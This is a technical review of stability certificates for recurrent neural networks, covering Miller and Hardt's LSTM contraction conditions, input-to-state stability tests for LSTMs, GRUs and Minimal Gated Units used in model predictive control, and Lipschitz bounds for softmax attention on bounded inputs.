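Repeating the step enough times makes the Euclidean gap shrink. For a vector with n entries, the Euclidean norm is at least the ∞-norm and at most √n times as large, so after r steps the Euclidean gap is at most √n · λ^r times its initial size. This factor drops below 1 once r exceeds log(√n)/log(1/λ). That threshold grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. Miller and Hardt use the number of hidden units d for n, but the state contains both c and h, so the safe choice is 2d. With d = 1,024 and λ = 0.9, 37 steps are enough.

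### The conditions in training

These conditions take little computation to enforce in the ∞-norm, because each row can be handled separately. After every gradient update, Miller and Hardt check the sum of absolute values in each row and scale down the rows over the limit. If the limit is 0.128, for example, they halve a row whose absolute values sum to 0.256. For an ordinary recurrent network, they limit the spectral norm instead, which requires a singular value decomposition after each update.

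They clipped the input entries to ±0.75 and the forget-gate biases to ±0.25, and kept the row sums of W_f below 0.128 and those of U_f at or below 0.25. Then u is at most 0.128 + 0.75 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5655, which keeps the forget gate below 0.64 and the cell state below 2.8. They also capped the row sums of W_i and W_o at 0.36 and those of W_z at 0.091. The cap on W_z is slightly above (1 − f)/4, but W_f is far enough below its own limit to compensate. If every row sum is at its cap, λ is about 0.997. Each step then contracts, but so slowly that a gap in the ∞-norm is guaranteed to halve only after about 235 steps. With 1,024 hidden units, any reduction in the Euclidean norm is guaranteed only after about 1,300 steps.

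In 2018 and 2019 it was unclear whether an LSTM under such limits could still learn anything useful. Miller and Hardt tuned unconstrained single-layer networks on four tasks, then retrained them with the conditions enforced and all other settings unchanged. The tasks were predicting the next notes in Bach chorales, labelling words in airline queries (slot filling), predicting the next word of a text, and predicting the next character.

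| Task and measure | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable | Plain recurrent network, unconstrained | Plain recurrent network, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Slot filling, F1 score (higher is better) | 95.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Words, Wikitext-2, perplexity (lower is better) | 95.7 | 113.2 | 146.7 | 143.5 |
| Characters, Penn Treebank, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

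The conditions reduced the LSTM's performance little or not at all on music and slot filling, but a lot on language. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose by 18%, and the stable LSTM lost its whole advantage over a plain recurrent network on characters.

Miller and Hardt consider the language gap largely illusory. They argue that the unconstrained language models are also stable on real data over many steps. They fixed inputs from the training data and used gradient ascent to search for the pair of states whose distance grows most. By this measure, the character model contracts over about 80 steps and the word model over about 100. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) reported a similar result for a 228-unit LSTM trained on Penn Treebank. Without input, two trajectories that started within 10⁻⁷ of each other were far apart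 after 50 steps, but with real text as input, even trajectories that started far apart converged.

This evidence is weaker than a certificate because gradient ascent can miss the worst pair of states. It therefore gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The evidence also doesn't show that the gap is illusory. A network that contracts over 80 steps can keep information for dozens of steps, but with a forget gate capped at 0.64, only about 1% of a cell's content can survive ten steps through the gate. More likely, the sufficient conditions are much stricter than stability requires, and Miller and Hardt suggest that weaker ones might narrow the gap. They also acknowledge that stability may reduce representational capacity.

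One of their experiments does show a benefit from instability. When they trained unconstrained models on short stretches of music, the models had an estimated λ of about 3.5 and predicted better than constrained ones. With longer stretches, the estimate fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

### What a contraction costs in memory

Miller and Hardt calculate how quickly a contracting network forgets its old inputs. Compare the full network with a truncated copy that starts from the zero state k steps ago and reads only the last k inputs. Let the step have Lipschitz constant L with respect to the input, and let the inputs have size at most B. If a zero state with zero input stays at zero, the full network's state never exceeds LB/(1 − λ), so this is also the largest gap at the moment the copy starts. Both then read the same inputs, and after k steps the gap is at most

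λ^k · LB/(1 − λ).

The two states are within ε of each other if k ≥ log(LB/((1 − λ)ε))/log(1/λ). With LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 66 steps for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. If the function that turns states into predictions is Lipschitz, the predictions are close as well. The truncated copy is a feed-forward network because it uses a fixed window of inputs, though writing it out as one requires k copies of the weights.

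Miller and Hardt also prove that training the truncated network leads to nearly the same weights as training the full one, if the gradient descent step size shrinks like 1/t. In their simulations, the bound failed for constant step sizes and for 1/√t. The required window grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, but the constants grow like powers of 1/(1 − λ), and they had to choose the simulation's parameters carefully to keep the bound from being vacuous. Their unconstrained networks for words and music, which the theorem doesn't cover, also gained little from windows beyond a certain length.

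Whether the lost memory matters depends on the task. In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song (2026) proves that if every step contracts by a factor ρ, the influence of the input j steps back is at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). Some forecasting problems need weights that decay more slowly, like a power of j. With ρ = 0.9, for example, the limit at j = 100 is about 0.00003 times the constant, while j^(−1.5) is 0.001. Song derives a minimum forecasting error from this mismatch. For weights that decay like j^(−1.5), reducing the error a hundredfold requires 1 − ρ to shrink about tenfold, apart from a logarithmic factor. Shrinking it that much does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

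Song's experiments support this explanation. A simple linear recurrence with a fixed contraction rate left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target's memory decayed at that same rate, 1.1% when it decayed as a power law, and 4.5% when it decayed exponentially but more slowly than the network's. Widening the network didn't help in the last case, so the contraction rate limited the fit rather than the network's size.

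Some kinds of forgetting reduce recall more than others. Kavuncu and Hafez also tested how well their looped networks recalled earlier rows of the automaton. At the longest horizon, the version with an input-dependent forget gate recalled 67.6% of rows exactly, while versions with a fixed decay rate recalled between 40% and 54%. An input-dependent gate can keep one piece of information and discard another, but a worst-case certificate must still use the largest value the gate can take.

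Contraction has advantages besides the certificate. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) finds that if small disturbances die out, an optimisation method can compute all the states of a long sequence together, which can be much faster than computing them one at a time. Miller and Hardt emphasise that the gradients of a stable network cannot explode, but this only means that they stay bounded however long the sequence is. The bound on how far a change in the weights moves the state contains the factor 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that this growth is an obstacle to training. Every step uses the same weights, so a longer memory accumulates the effects of more updates, and gradients can explode even though the dynamics remain stable.

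### The GRU and other states that are bounded by construction

The GRU needs no cell bound, because the box from −1 to 1 is an invariant set for its state. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) proves that a state starting outside the box moves steadily towards it and enters it after finitely many steps. A change in the update gate is multiplied by the difference between the old state and the candidate, which is at most 2 inside the box. In the LSTM, the corresponding factor is the cell bound, which is 10 for f = 0.9 and grows without limit as f approaches 1.

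This also limits what the GRU can compute. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out that an LSTM can count by holding its forget and input gates near 1 and adding 1 or −1 to a cell. They trained small networks to recognise strings of n letters a followed by n letters b, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, whereas the GRU made errors from n = 39, well within its training range. On random test strings, the LSTM was right 100% of the time and the GRU 87%. An LSTM that satisfies Miller and Hardt's conditions cannot count this way either, because with a forget gate below 0.64 no cell can go past 2.8. Tying the LSTM's input gate to 1 − f_t also prevents counting, because it turns the cell update into an average like the GRU's.

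A state that is bounded by construction need not contract. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* describes a two-unit LSTM that behaves chaotically when it receives no input, and reports that GRUs can be chaotic too. The paper's proposed alternative, the chaos-free network, applies a tanh to the old state before the forget gate multiplies it. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that its state stays between −2 and 2 for any input, and give a sufficient condition for two trajectories to converge:

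f + ‖R_f‖/4 + ‖R_i‖ · m/4 < 1,

where R_f and R_i are the recurrent weights of the forget and input gates and m < 1 bounds the candidate. The cell bound C has disappeared, because the forget gate now multiplies a tanh. Even so, the networks they trained without constraints consistently violated the condition.

They then removed the hidden state from the gates, which sets R_f and R_i to zero. With bounded inputs, f is below 1, so every layer contracts regardless of the weights learned in training. The gates of a single layer then depend only on the current input, but in a stack of layers, each upper layer's input is the state of the layer below, so its gates can still depend on earlier inputs.

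## Testing LSTMs and GRUs for stability under changing inputs

Miller and Hardt's contraction test compares two copies of a network that start in different states and receive the same inputs. Control engineers usually need a stronger guarantee. They train an LSTM or GRU to imitate a physical process, such as a chemical reactor, and a controller uses the trained model to plan. The model's inputs and starting state are both slightly wrong, because the sensors are noisy and nobody can measure the correct starting state. Input-to-state stability (ISS) and its incremental form (δISS), two properties from control theory, cover this situation.

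### Bounded states and converging trajectories

ISS limits how large the state can get. Let s_k be the state after k steps (for an LSTM, c and h together) and u the input sequence. A network is ISS if, for every starting state and input sequence in the stated sets,

‖s_k‖ ≤ β(‖s_0‖, k) + γ(max ‖u‖).

The function β increases with the size of the starting state and fades to zero as k grows. The function γ is zero at zero and increases with the largest input. δISS has the same form, with differences in place of sizes:

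‖s_k − s′_k‖ ≤ β(‖s_0 − s′_0‖, k) + γ(max ‖u − u′‖).

A contraction is the simplest case. If every step has Lipschitz constant λ < 1 in the state and L in the input, the network is δISS. After k steps, β is λ^k times the starting gap between the states, and γ is L/(1 − λ) times the largest gap between the inputs.

The scalar system x₊ = x/2 + u·tanh(3x) is input-to-state stable (ISS) but not incrementally input-to-state stable (δISS). It is ISS because |tanh| never exceeds 1, so |x_k| is at most |x_0|/2^k + 2·max|u|. But if u stays at 1, the state approaches a value near 2 from x_0 = 0.01 and a value near −2 from x_0 = −0.01. The system is not δISS because these two trajectories have identical inputs but end up about 4 apart.

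ISS is therefore enough if only the size of the state matters. A robustness certificate needs δISS, because nearby inputs have to give nearby trajectories. In a gated network with bounded inputs, the state is bounded even without a test, by the box from −1 to 1 for the GRU and by the cell bound for the LSTM. An ISS test adds a bound that shrinks as the inputs and biases shrink. This bound needs a separate term for the biases because a network with biases may not settle at zero when its input is zero. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* that the property is therefore, strictly, "practical" stability.

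### The 2×2 matrix test for an LSTM

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give a δISS test that needs only the trained weights and a bound on the inputs. As before, W multiplies the hidden state and U the input. Their paper uses these letters the other way round and gives the name "hidden state" to the cell state, so its formulas need translating. The test has five steps:

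1. Bound the inputs, usually by scaling the data so that every entry lies between −1 and 1.
2. Compute the largest value of each gate. For every row, add up the absolute values of the recurrent weights, the input weights (times the input bound) and the bias, and apply the sigmoid to the largest total. Call the results f, i and o. The same calculation with tanh gives z, the largest size of the candidate.
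3. Find an invariant set. A cell state that starts within C = i·z/(1 − f) stays there, so tanh(c) stays within T = tanh(C).
4. Bound the gaps Δc and Δh between two trajectories after one step by a 2×2 matrix M times the gaps before it, plus a term for the difference between the inputs.
5. Check that the spectral radius of M (its largest absolute eigenvalue) is below 1.

The matrix comes from adding and subtracting mixed terms, as in the product rule. The norms of the weight matrices are spectral norms, because the gaps are Euclidean lengths:

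```
α = C·‖W_f‖/4 + i·‖W_z‖ + z·‖W_i‖/4

M = [ f       α                 ]
    [ o·f     o·α + T·‖W_o‖/4   ]
```

The first row bounds the new gap in c. The forget gate multiplies the old gap in c by at most f. A gap in h changes the forget gate, the candidate and the input gate, which gives the three terms of α. Because h is o∘tanh(c), the second row is o times the first plus a term for the change in the output gate.

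If the inputs agree, the gaps after k steps are at most M^k times the original gaps. M^k goes to zero exactly when the spectral radius of M is below 1, though one of the gaps may still grow in the first few steps.

Terzi and colleagues also write the last step as two inequalities in the weights. The second follows from the first, so one is enough:

o·α < (1 − f)·(1 − T·‖W_o‖/4).

### A worked example, and what a failed test means

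For a single-unit LSTM with gate maxima of 0.8, a candidate maximum of 0.9 and four equal recurrent weights, C = 0.8 · 0.9/0.2 = 3.6 and T is about 0.9985.

| Every recurrent weight | α | First row of M | Second row of M | Spectral radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.8, 0.385 | 0.64, 0.358 | 1.12 | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.8, 0.096 | 0.64, 0.089 | 0.88 | Passes |

The largest weight that passes the matrix test is about 0.126. At 0.05, the forget-gate weight still violates Miller and Hardt's row condition, which requires it to be below (1 − f)² = 0.04. Their contraction rate λ, computed directly, is 0.94 at this weight and reaches 1 at about 0.073. The matrix test allows larger weights because it uses the actual maxima of the input gate, output gate and candidate, while λ uses 1 for each, and because it tracks the gaps in c and h separately.

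The same calculation bounds the effect of a lasting difference between two input sequences. Suppose the recurrent weights are 0.05, the input weights are all 0.5, and the gate maxima are still 0.8. If the inputs differ by at most ε at every step, the long-run gap between their states is at most about 8ε in c and 6.6ε in h, however long the sequences are.

A network can fail the test and still be stable. Suppose biases alone hold all three gates at 0.8, and the candidate's recurrent weight is −0.5. The spectral radius is 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.12, so the test fails. But a larger c raises h, which lowers the candidate and partly offsets the increase in c. After the first step, h equals 0.8·tanh(c), so the slope of the new c with respect to the old one lies between 0.48 and 0.8. Any two trajectories with the same inputs therefore converge.

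With a weight of +0.5, no input and no candidate bias, the actual slope at c = 0 is 1.12, and trajectories that start on either side of zero move apart. The test returns 1.12 in both cases because taking a norm removes the sign.

### From a stable model to a controller

Terzi and colleagues wanted δISS for model predictive control. At each time step, the controller uses the model to predict the effects of possible future inputs, chooses the best sequence and applies its first input. The prediction starts from the current state, which an observer has to estimate. Their observer is a second copy of the LSTM that corrects its gates using the difference between measured and predicted outputs. With δISS, an error in the initial estimate fades even without this correction, but the correction makes it fade faster. They use a second 2×2 matrix to certify that the corrected observer still converges.

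The proof that the controller settles at its target assumes that the plant behaves exactly like the LSTM. This was nearly true in a simulated pH neutralisation process, but near pH 8 the estimate had a constant error because the LSTM and the simulator responded differently to the same input. The proof therefore applies only to the LSTM, and the difference between the LSTM and the plant needs a separate bound.

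In *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Schimperna and Magni (2023) deal with constant errors of this kind by having the observer estimate a disturbance as well as the state. They also use M to calculate how far the controller must stay inside its output limits to allow for estimation errors. Their restatement of α has the candidate's matrix in the last term, where W_i belongs, so the formula from Terzi and colleagues is safer to use.

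### Simpler and looser LSTM conditions

ISS conditions are simpler because they follow one trajectory instead of comparing two. A gate then matters only through its largest value, and its slope drops out. An early condition comes from Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, who measure the state by the sum of the absolute values in c and h. If this sum shrinks at every step, apart from what the inputs and biases add, the network is ISS. Two inequalities ensure this:

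(1 + o)·f < 1 and (1 + o)·i·‖W_z‖₁ < 1,

where ‖W_z‖₁ is the largest absolute column sum. The first is severe. The maxima in step 2 are never below 0.5, because the sigmoid acts on a sum of absolute values. So f has to stay below 2/3, and less than 2% of a cell's content can survive ten steps through the forget gate.

The ISS condition of Terzi and colleagues is much looser:

f + o·i·‖W_z‖ < 1.

This condition allows a forget gate as close to 1 as desired if W_z is small enough. Every network that passes the δISS test also satisfies this condition.

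In *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025) work in the ∞-norm and obtain the condition f + i·‖W_z‖ < 1, which omits the output gate. They argue that training is more stable with fewer parameters in the condition. But the condition is stricter than necessary because they bound the ISS version of M by its ∞-norm. Using its spectral radius instead would restore the output-gate factor o. With all gate maxima at 0.8, this would raise the limit on ‖W_z‖ from 0.25 to about 0.31.

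Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023) prove in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* that a stacked LSTM is δISS if every layer passes the δISS test of Terzi and colleagues. Each upper layer takes as input the hidden state of the layer below, which never exceeds 1, so its gate maxima are as easy to compute as those of the first layer.

However, a stack can take much longer to forget. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) derives an explicit bound on the gap. For two layers whose matrices have the same spectral radius ρ, the effect of a gap in the lower layer on the upper one contains the factor (t + 1)·ρ^t after t steps. With ρ = 0.95, this factor rises to about 7.5 near step 19 before falling.

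Yoshihara and colleagues also make the test less strict by repeating steps 2 and 3. The first pass assumes only that |h| is at most 1. It produces o and T, which give a smaller limit on the hidden state, o·T. Using this limit in step 2 lowers the gate maxima, which shrinks the invariant set again, and so on. The spectral radius never rises from one pass to the next. They also keep the sign of the gate biases, so a bias of −3 no longer counts as +3. The only added requirement is that the network start inside the smaller set, which a zero starting state always does.

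Repeating the steps 20 times lowered the spectral radius of 20 LSTMs with random weights by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then passed the test. The size of the reduction depends on how much of each gate's argument comes from h. In the single-unit example with weights of 0.2, most of the argument comes from the input and the bias, and if the bias is positive, repeating the steps only lowers the radius from 1.12 to 1.10. The reduction was also small for networks that Yoshihara and colleagues trained on a model of two water tanks.

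Their main aim was to bound the recovery time, which is the number of steps a network needs after a temporary input disturbance for its output to return to within a chosen tolerance of the undisturbed output. They started from the largest gap that the invariant set allows and counted the steps until that gap had shrunk enough to meet the tolerance. The bound depends only on the weights, so it holds for any disturbance within the input limits, but it can be far longer than the actual recovery time.

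### The GRU and the Minimal Gated Unit

The GRU has a single state, so its test needs no matrix. Let r and z now be the largest values of the reset and update gates, and n the largest size of the candidate, with all norms ∞-norms. Bonassi and colleagues show that a single-layer GRU is ISS if r·‖W_n‖ < 1. If it starts inside the box from −1 to 1, it is δISS if

‖W_n‖·(r + ‖W_r‖/4) + (1 + n)·‖W_z‖ / (4(1 − z)) < 1.

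The condition follows from comparing two states separated by a gap Δ. The update gate carries over at most z·Δ of that gap from the old state, leaving (1 − z)·Δ for the other two contributions. The candidate contributes (1 − z)·Δ times the first term. A change in the update gate contributes up to (1 + n)·‖W_z‖·Δ/4, because the gate multiplies the difference between the old state and the candidate. Dividing by (1 − z)·Δ gives the condition.

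With the same values as the single-unit LSTM (gates 0.8, candidate 0.9, weights 0.2), the left side is 0.645, so the GRU passes the test that the LSTM fails. The GRU's gap is multiplied by at most 0.93 at each step, and the weights could rise to about 0.31 before the GRU fails. A change in the gate is multiplied by at most 1.9 in the GRU, compared with 3.6 in the LSTM.

Bonassi and colleagues give a stricter condition for starting states outside the box. The weaker condition still applies once the state has entered the box. A deep GRU, like a deep LSTM, is δISS if every layer is δISS.

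The Minimal Gated Unit merges the two gates of the GRU into one:

```
f_t = σ(W_f h_{t−1} + U_f x_t)
n_t = tanh(W_n (f_t ∘ h_{t−1}) + U_n x_t)
h_t = (1 − f_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + f_t ∘ n_t
```

A minimal gated unit needs two-thirds as many parameters as a GRU layer of the same size, which matters for controllers with little memory. As in a GRU, its new state is a weighted average, so a state whose entries start between −1 and 1 stays in that range. De Carli and colleagues prove that the unit is input-to-state stable (ISS) if f·‖W_n‖ < 1, where f is the largest gate value and W_n holds the candidate's recurrent weights. They also give a condition for incremental ISS (δISS). The same gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate and how much of it the candidate replaces, so a unit whose gate can close almost completely may forget very slowly.

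A GRU can also be designed to contract. In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026) treat a recurrent network as a series of small steps h₊ = h + δ·g(h, x), which approximates the differential equation dh/dt = g(h, x). They require every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ to be at most −2, where J is the Jacobian of g with respect to h. The gap between two solutions of the differential equation then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

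Unlike a norm, this condition takes signs into account. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−3, −1) satisfies it although its norm is about 3.2, because the two off-diagonal entries only rotate the gap. The step size δ must also be small enough. With this matrix as J, the update h₊ = h + δ·J·h contracts only if δ is below 0.2.

Andrieu and colleagues build a contracting GRU from this condition and use it to estimate the state of a real mobile robot. Multiplying g by a gain κ speeds up the forgetting to e^(−κt). However, their bound on the Lipschitz constant of the function that maps h back to the robot's state grows as a power of κ, so faster forgetting can require a larger network to learn that function.

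### What the conditions cost in training

All these conditions can be checked after training, but an ordinary network will often fail them, so the alternative is to impose them during training. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues trained an LSTM with only five units, so they could use an optimiser that accepts constraints directly. Common deep learning software does not, and most later work adds a penalty to the loss when the condition fails or holds by too small a margin. A penalty doesn't guarantee stability, so the condition still needs to be checked at the end. In their LSTM and Minimal Gated Unit papers, De Carli and colleagues check it by keeping only weights that both satisfy the condition and improve the validation error. For the Minimal Gated Unit, they also tested a preliminary optimisation that finds stable starting weights, and a method that moves the weights back into a convex set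 of stable weights during training.

In the table, a fit of 100% is a perfect prediction. The definitions of fit differ slightly between papers.

| Source | Network and property | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassi and colleagues, 2019 | LSTM, ISS | Simulated pH neutralisation | Fit 98% |
| Terzi and colleagues, 2019 | LSTM, δISS | Simulated pH neutralisation | Fit 96.5% |
| Bonassi and colleagues, 2020 | Three-layer GRU, δISS | Four simulated water tanks | Fit 97.05%, against 97.21% without the condition |
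| Bonassi and colleagues, 2023 | Two-layer LSTM, δISS | Brake-by-wire actuator | Fit 88.6% |
| De Carli and colleagues, 2025 | Three-layer LSTM, ISS | Industrial oven for shrink-wrapping bottles | Better fit than without the condition |
| Yoshihara and colleagues, 2025 | LSTM, δISS | Two simulated water tanks | Error rises as the required recovery gets faster |
| De Carli and colleagues, 2026 | Minimal Gated Unit, δISS | Silverbox, a measured benchmark | Captured the dynamics, while other stable recurrent networks did not |
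| Andrieu and colleagues, 2026 | Contracting GRU | Mobile robot | Better than an ordinary GRU, with more stable training |

The four-tank experiment is the clearest measurement of how the δISS condition affects fit and training time. Bonassi and colleagues trained the same GRU with and without the condition, which lowered the fit by only 0.16 percentage points but increased training from 383 passes through the data to 640. They attribute the small loss of fit to the tanks, which appeared to be δISS in 2,000 simulated comparisons, so the condition made the network forget much as the tanks already seemed to.

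The oven result is weaker evidence that stability improves accuracy, because De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues tuned the layer sizes and learning rate for the stable networks, reused those settings for the unconstrained ones, and tested on a single experiment. On Silverbox, the other stable recurrent networks did not converge to a reliable model, so requiring stability can also greatly reduce performance. Yoshihara and colleagues expect a larger reduction on tasks that depend on long-term memory, which is consistent with the performance losses Miller and Hardt measured on language.

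In the network that Terzi and colleagues obtained, which passed the stability test, the gates practically did not respond to the hidden state. The recurrent matrices of all three gates had norms of only about 0.01, against 0.4 for the candidate, although the forget gate could still reach 0.82 and the spectral radius was 0.95. This evidently did no harm for a pH reactor. The chaos-free networks described earlier remove the gates' dependence on the hidden state by design when their gates read only the input.

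Andrieu and colleagues report that ordinary GRUs trained on the robot data without any constraint became contracting. This supports Miller and Hardt's view that networks trained on real data are often stable even when they violate the sufficient conditions. But the result covers only one task, so a certificate still needs a condition that the trained weights satisfy.

### Less conservative alternatives

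Bonassi and colleagues acknowledge that their GRU condition may be very conservative, and the four-tank experiment suggests how much. The condition requires its left side to be below 1. For the GRU trained without the condition, it was above 3,000, yet the network followed a stable process closely on every test sequence. Much of such an excess can come from the factor 1/(1 − z), which grows exponentially with the update gate's weights. The LSTM's cell bound grows in the same way with the forget gate's weights.

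One way to avoid worst-case norms is to write the network as a Lur'e system, a linear system with fixed scalar nonlinearities such as tanh in its feedback loop. The analysis uses only the fact that the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so if two trajectories differ by Δv before a tanh and by Δw after it, then Δw·(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. If the trajectories' states differ by Δs, the goal is to find a positive definite matrix P such that the weighted squared gap ΔsᵀPΔs shrinks at every time step for all changes that satisfy these inequalities. Finding P is a linear matrix inequality problem, which is convex and can be handled by standard solvers.

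This problem uses the full weight matrices, including their signs and directions. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral norm of about 2.1, so it fails any test based on that norm. But both its eigenvalues are 0.5, and a suitable P shows that it contracts.

Gated networks do not fit this form directly, because the slope of f∘c with respect to the gate is c, which has no fixed bound. The method can include such products only after an invariant set has bounded c, so it still needs the first three steps of the matrix test. Another option is a different architecture, such as recurrent equilibrium networks, which have a Lur'e structure and guaranteed stability. Schimperna and Magni note that their control method would work with these as well as with an LSTM.

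Solving the matrix inequality also takes much more computation. For an LSTM with 1,024 units, the state has 2,048 entries, so P has about 2.1 million unknowns, whereas the 2×2 test needs only four spectral norms and a few row sums. The Lur'e approach is therefore practical mainly for small networks, such as the models with five to eight units per layer in several of these experiments.

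## Bounding softmax attention on bounded inputs

An LSTM whose forget gate stays below 1 keeps its cell state bounded, but self-attention has no such mechanism. The softmax bounds the attention weights but not the scores it takes as input or the values those weights multiply, so dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound. It has a local bound if every input vector (token) x₁, …, xₙ stays within a known distance R of zero.

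### Why attention has no global bound

Kim and colleagues proved this by finding inputs at which the Jacobian grows without limit. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and all the weight matrices equal 1. The score of token j for query i is then xᵢxⱼ, and the output yᵢ is a weighted average of the tokens.

Suppose the first token is zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends equally to all n tokens, however large they are. Moving it slightly can change its output y₁ in three ways:

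- As a value, it enters the average with weight 1/n.
- As a key, it changes only the score x₁², whose slope is zero at x₁ = 0.
- As a query, it changes the score of each token j at the rate xⱼ. This changes y₁ at the rate Σⱼ (1/n)(xⱼ − y₁)xⱼ, which is the variance of the tokens.

The derivative of y₁ is therefore the variance plus 1/n, and the variance has no upper limit. For the three tokens 0, R and −R, the derivative is 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 0.67.

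The slope is this steep only in a narrow region. With R = 100, it falls from 6,667 at x₁ = 0 to about 0.46 at x₁ = 0.1, where the softmax puts almost all the weight on the token at 100. As with a half-open gate, a certified bound must still be at least as large as the slope at the steepest point, unless the input set excludes that point.

Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors, several heads and every p-norm, and show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not make attention Lipschitz. They add that training could become unstable when some inputs are near zero and others are large, because attention is steep there. Attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs because its scores are bilinear in the input, as the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. Luo and colleagues at one point attribute the result to the unlimited sequence length, but the example above has only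 three tokens.

Bounding the scores alone would not be enough either. One factor of R in 2R²/3 comes from the size of the keys, which determines how fast the scores change, and the other comes from the spread of the values, which determines how much a change in the weights affects the output.

### Splitting the two nested products

The same three roles give a bound for vectors. Combine the query and key matrices into S = W_QᵀW_K/√d, so that the score is s_ij = xᵢᵀSxⱼ (many papers call this matrix, or its transpose, A). Let x̄ᵢ be the average of the tokens under the attention weights of query i. If each token xⱼ moves by a small δⱼ, applying the product rule to the weights and values, and then to the queries and keys, splits the change in output i into three terms, which W_V then multiplies:

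```
values:   Σ_j a_ij δ_j
query:    Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x̄_i) (δ_iᵀ S x_j)
keys:     Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x̄_i) (x_iᵀ S δ_j)
```

The bound on the value term does not depend on R, because an average of the changes is never longer than the longest change. The query term is a covariance matrix times Sᵀδᵢ. For tokens in a ball of radius R, the covariance matrix has norm at most R², so this term is at most ‖S‖R² times the length of δᵢ. The bound on the key term also has the factor ‖S‖R², with one R from the query xᵢ and the other from the spread of the tokens around x̄ᵢ.

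To bound the whole layer in the Euclidean norm, the terms have to be combined over all n outputs. Let c be the largest total weight that any single token receives from all the queries. The value term is then at most √c times the size of the input change, the query term at most ‖S‖R² times, and the key term at most ‖S‖R²√c times. Adding them gives

‖W_V‖ · (√c + ‖S‖R²(1 + √c)).

All matrix norms here are spectral norms. Each query gives a token a weight of at most 1, so c is at most n, and replacing c by n gives a bound that holds on the whole ball.

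Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use the same three terms but combine them more loosely. Their stated bound is

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖S‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) improves this to ‖W_V‖ · √n · (1 + 2‖S‖R²). With ‖W_V‖ = 1, ‖S‖R² = 100 and 1,000 tokens, the stated bound of Castin and colleagues is about 10,960, the bound of Yudin and colleagues is about 6,360, and the direct sum is about 3,290. All three grow like √n and R².

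Biases change the bound only slightly. A key bias adds the same amount to every score of a query, so it cancels in the softmax, and a value bias shifts all outputs equally. A query bias b adds R·‖W_Kᵀb‖/√d to the factor ‖S‖R² in the key term. For several heads, Castin and colleagues multiply each head's bound by the norm of its output matrix and add the results.

R bounds the tokens' distance from zero, but the covariance and the slopes of a softmax average depend only on differences between tokens. So if the tokens lie within a small ball around some other point, the ball's radius can replace one R in the key term and both in the query term.

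### Where the sequence length comes from

The matrix P of attention weights is row-stochastic, so each output is a weighted average of the values. No output can be longer than the longest value, but one value can be copied into every output. If every query attends only to the first token, moving that token's value by 1 moves all n outputs by 1. The combined change has Euclidean length √n, which is the largest operator norm P can have. If every query attends equally to all tokens, the norm is 1, the smallest possible.

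This arrangement requires tokens that attract everyone's attention, and Castin and colleagues construct them. Suppose S has an eigenvalue −γ with unit eigenvector u. Put the first token at Ru and all the others at −Ru. Each of the others then has a score of γR² for the first token and −γR² for every token in its own group, so its weight on the first token is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2γR²)).

If W_V is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1) times this weight, and so at least √(n − 1)/2 when n ≤ 1 + e^(2γR²). A positive eigenvalue also works, with the other tokens at Ru/2, but it counts for only an eighth as much. Castin and colleagues found γR² between about 100 and 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. The limit on n is then at least e²⁰⁰, so √n growth is possible at every practical length.

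The factors R² and √n can occur together. Let S be the negative of the 2×2 identity matrix, and let W_V be the identity. Place one token at (0, R), one at (0, −R), and the other n − 2 at (−R, 0). Each of these n − 2 tokens has a score of 0 with each of the first two tokens and −R² with each token in its own group, so for R = 10 it splits its attention almost equally between the first two. Moving the first token to the right and the second to the left by equal amounts shifts attention from one to the other in all n − 2 outputs. For R = 10 and n = 1,000, the outputs change by about 2,230 times the input change, against an upper bound of about 3,290. A bound that uses only ‖W_V‖, ‖S‖, R and n therefore cannot be much smaller than this upper bound.

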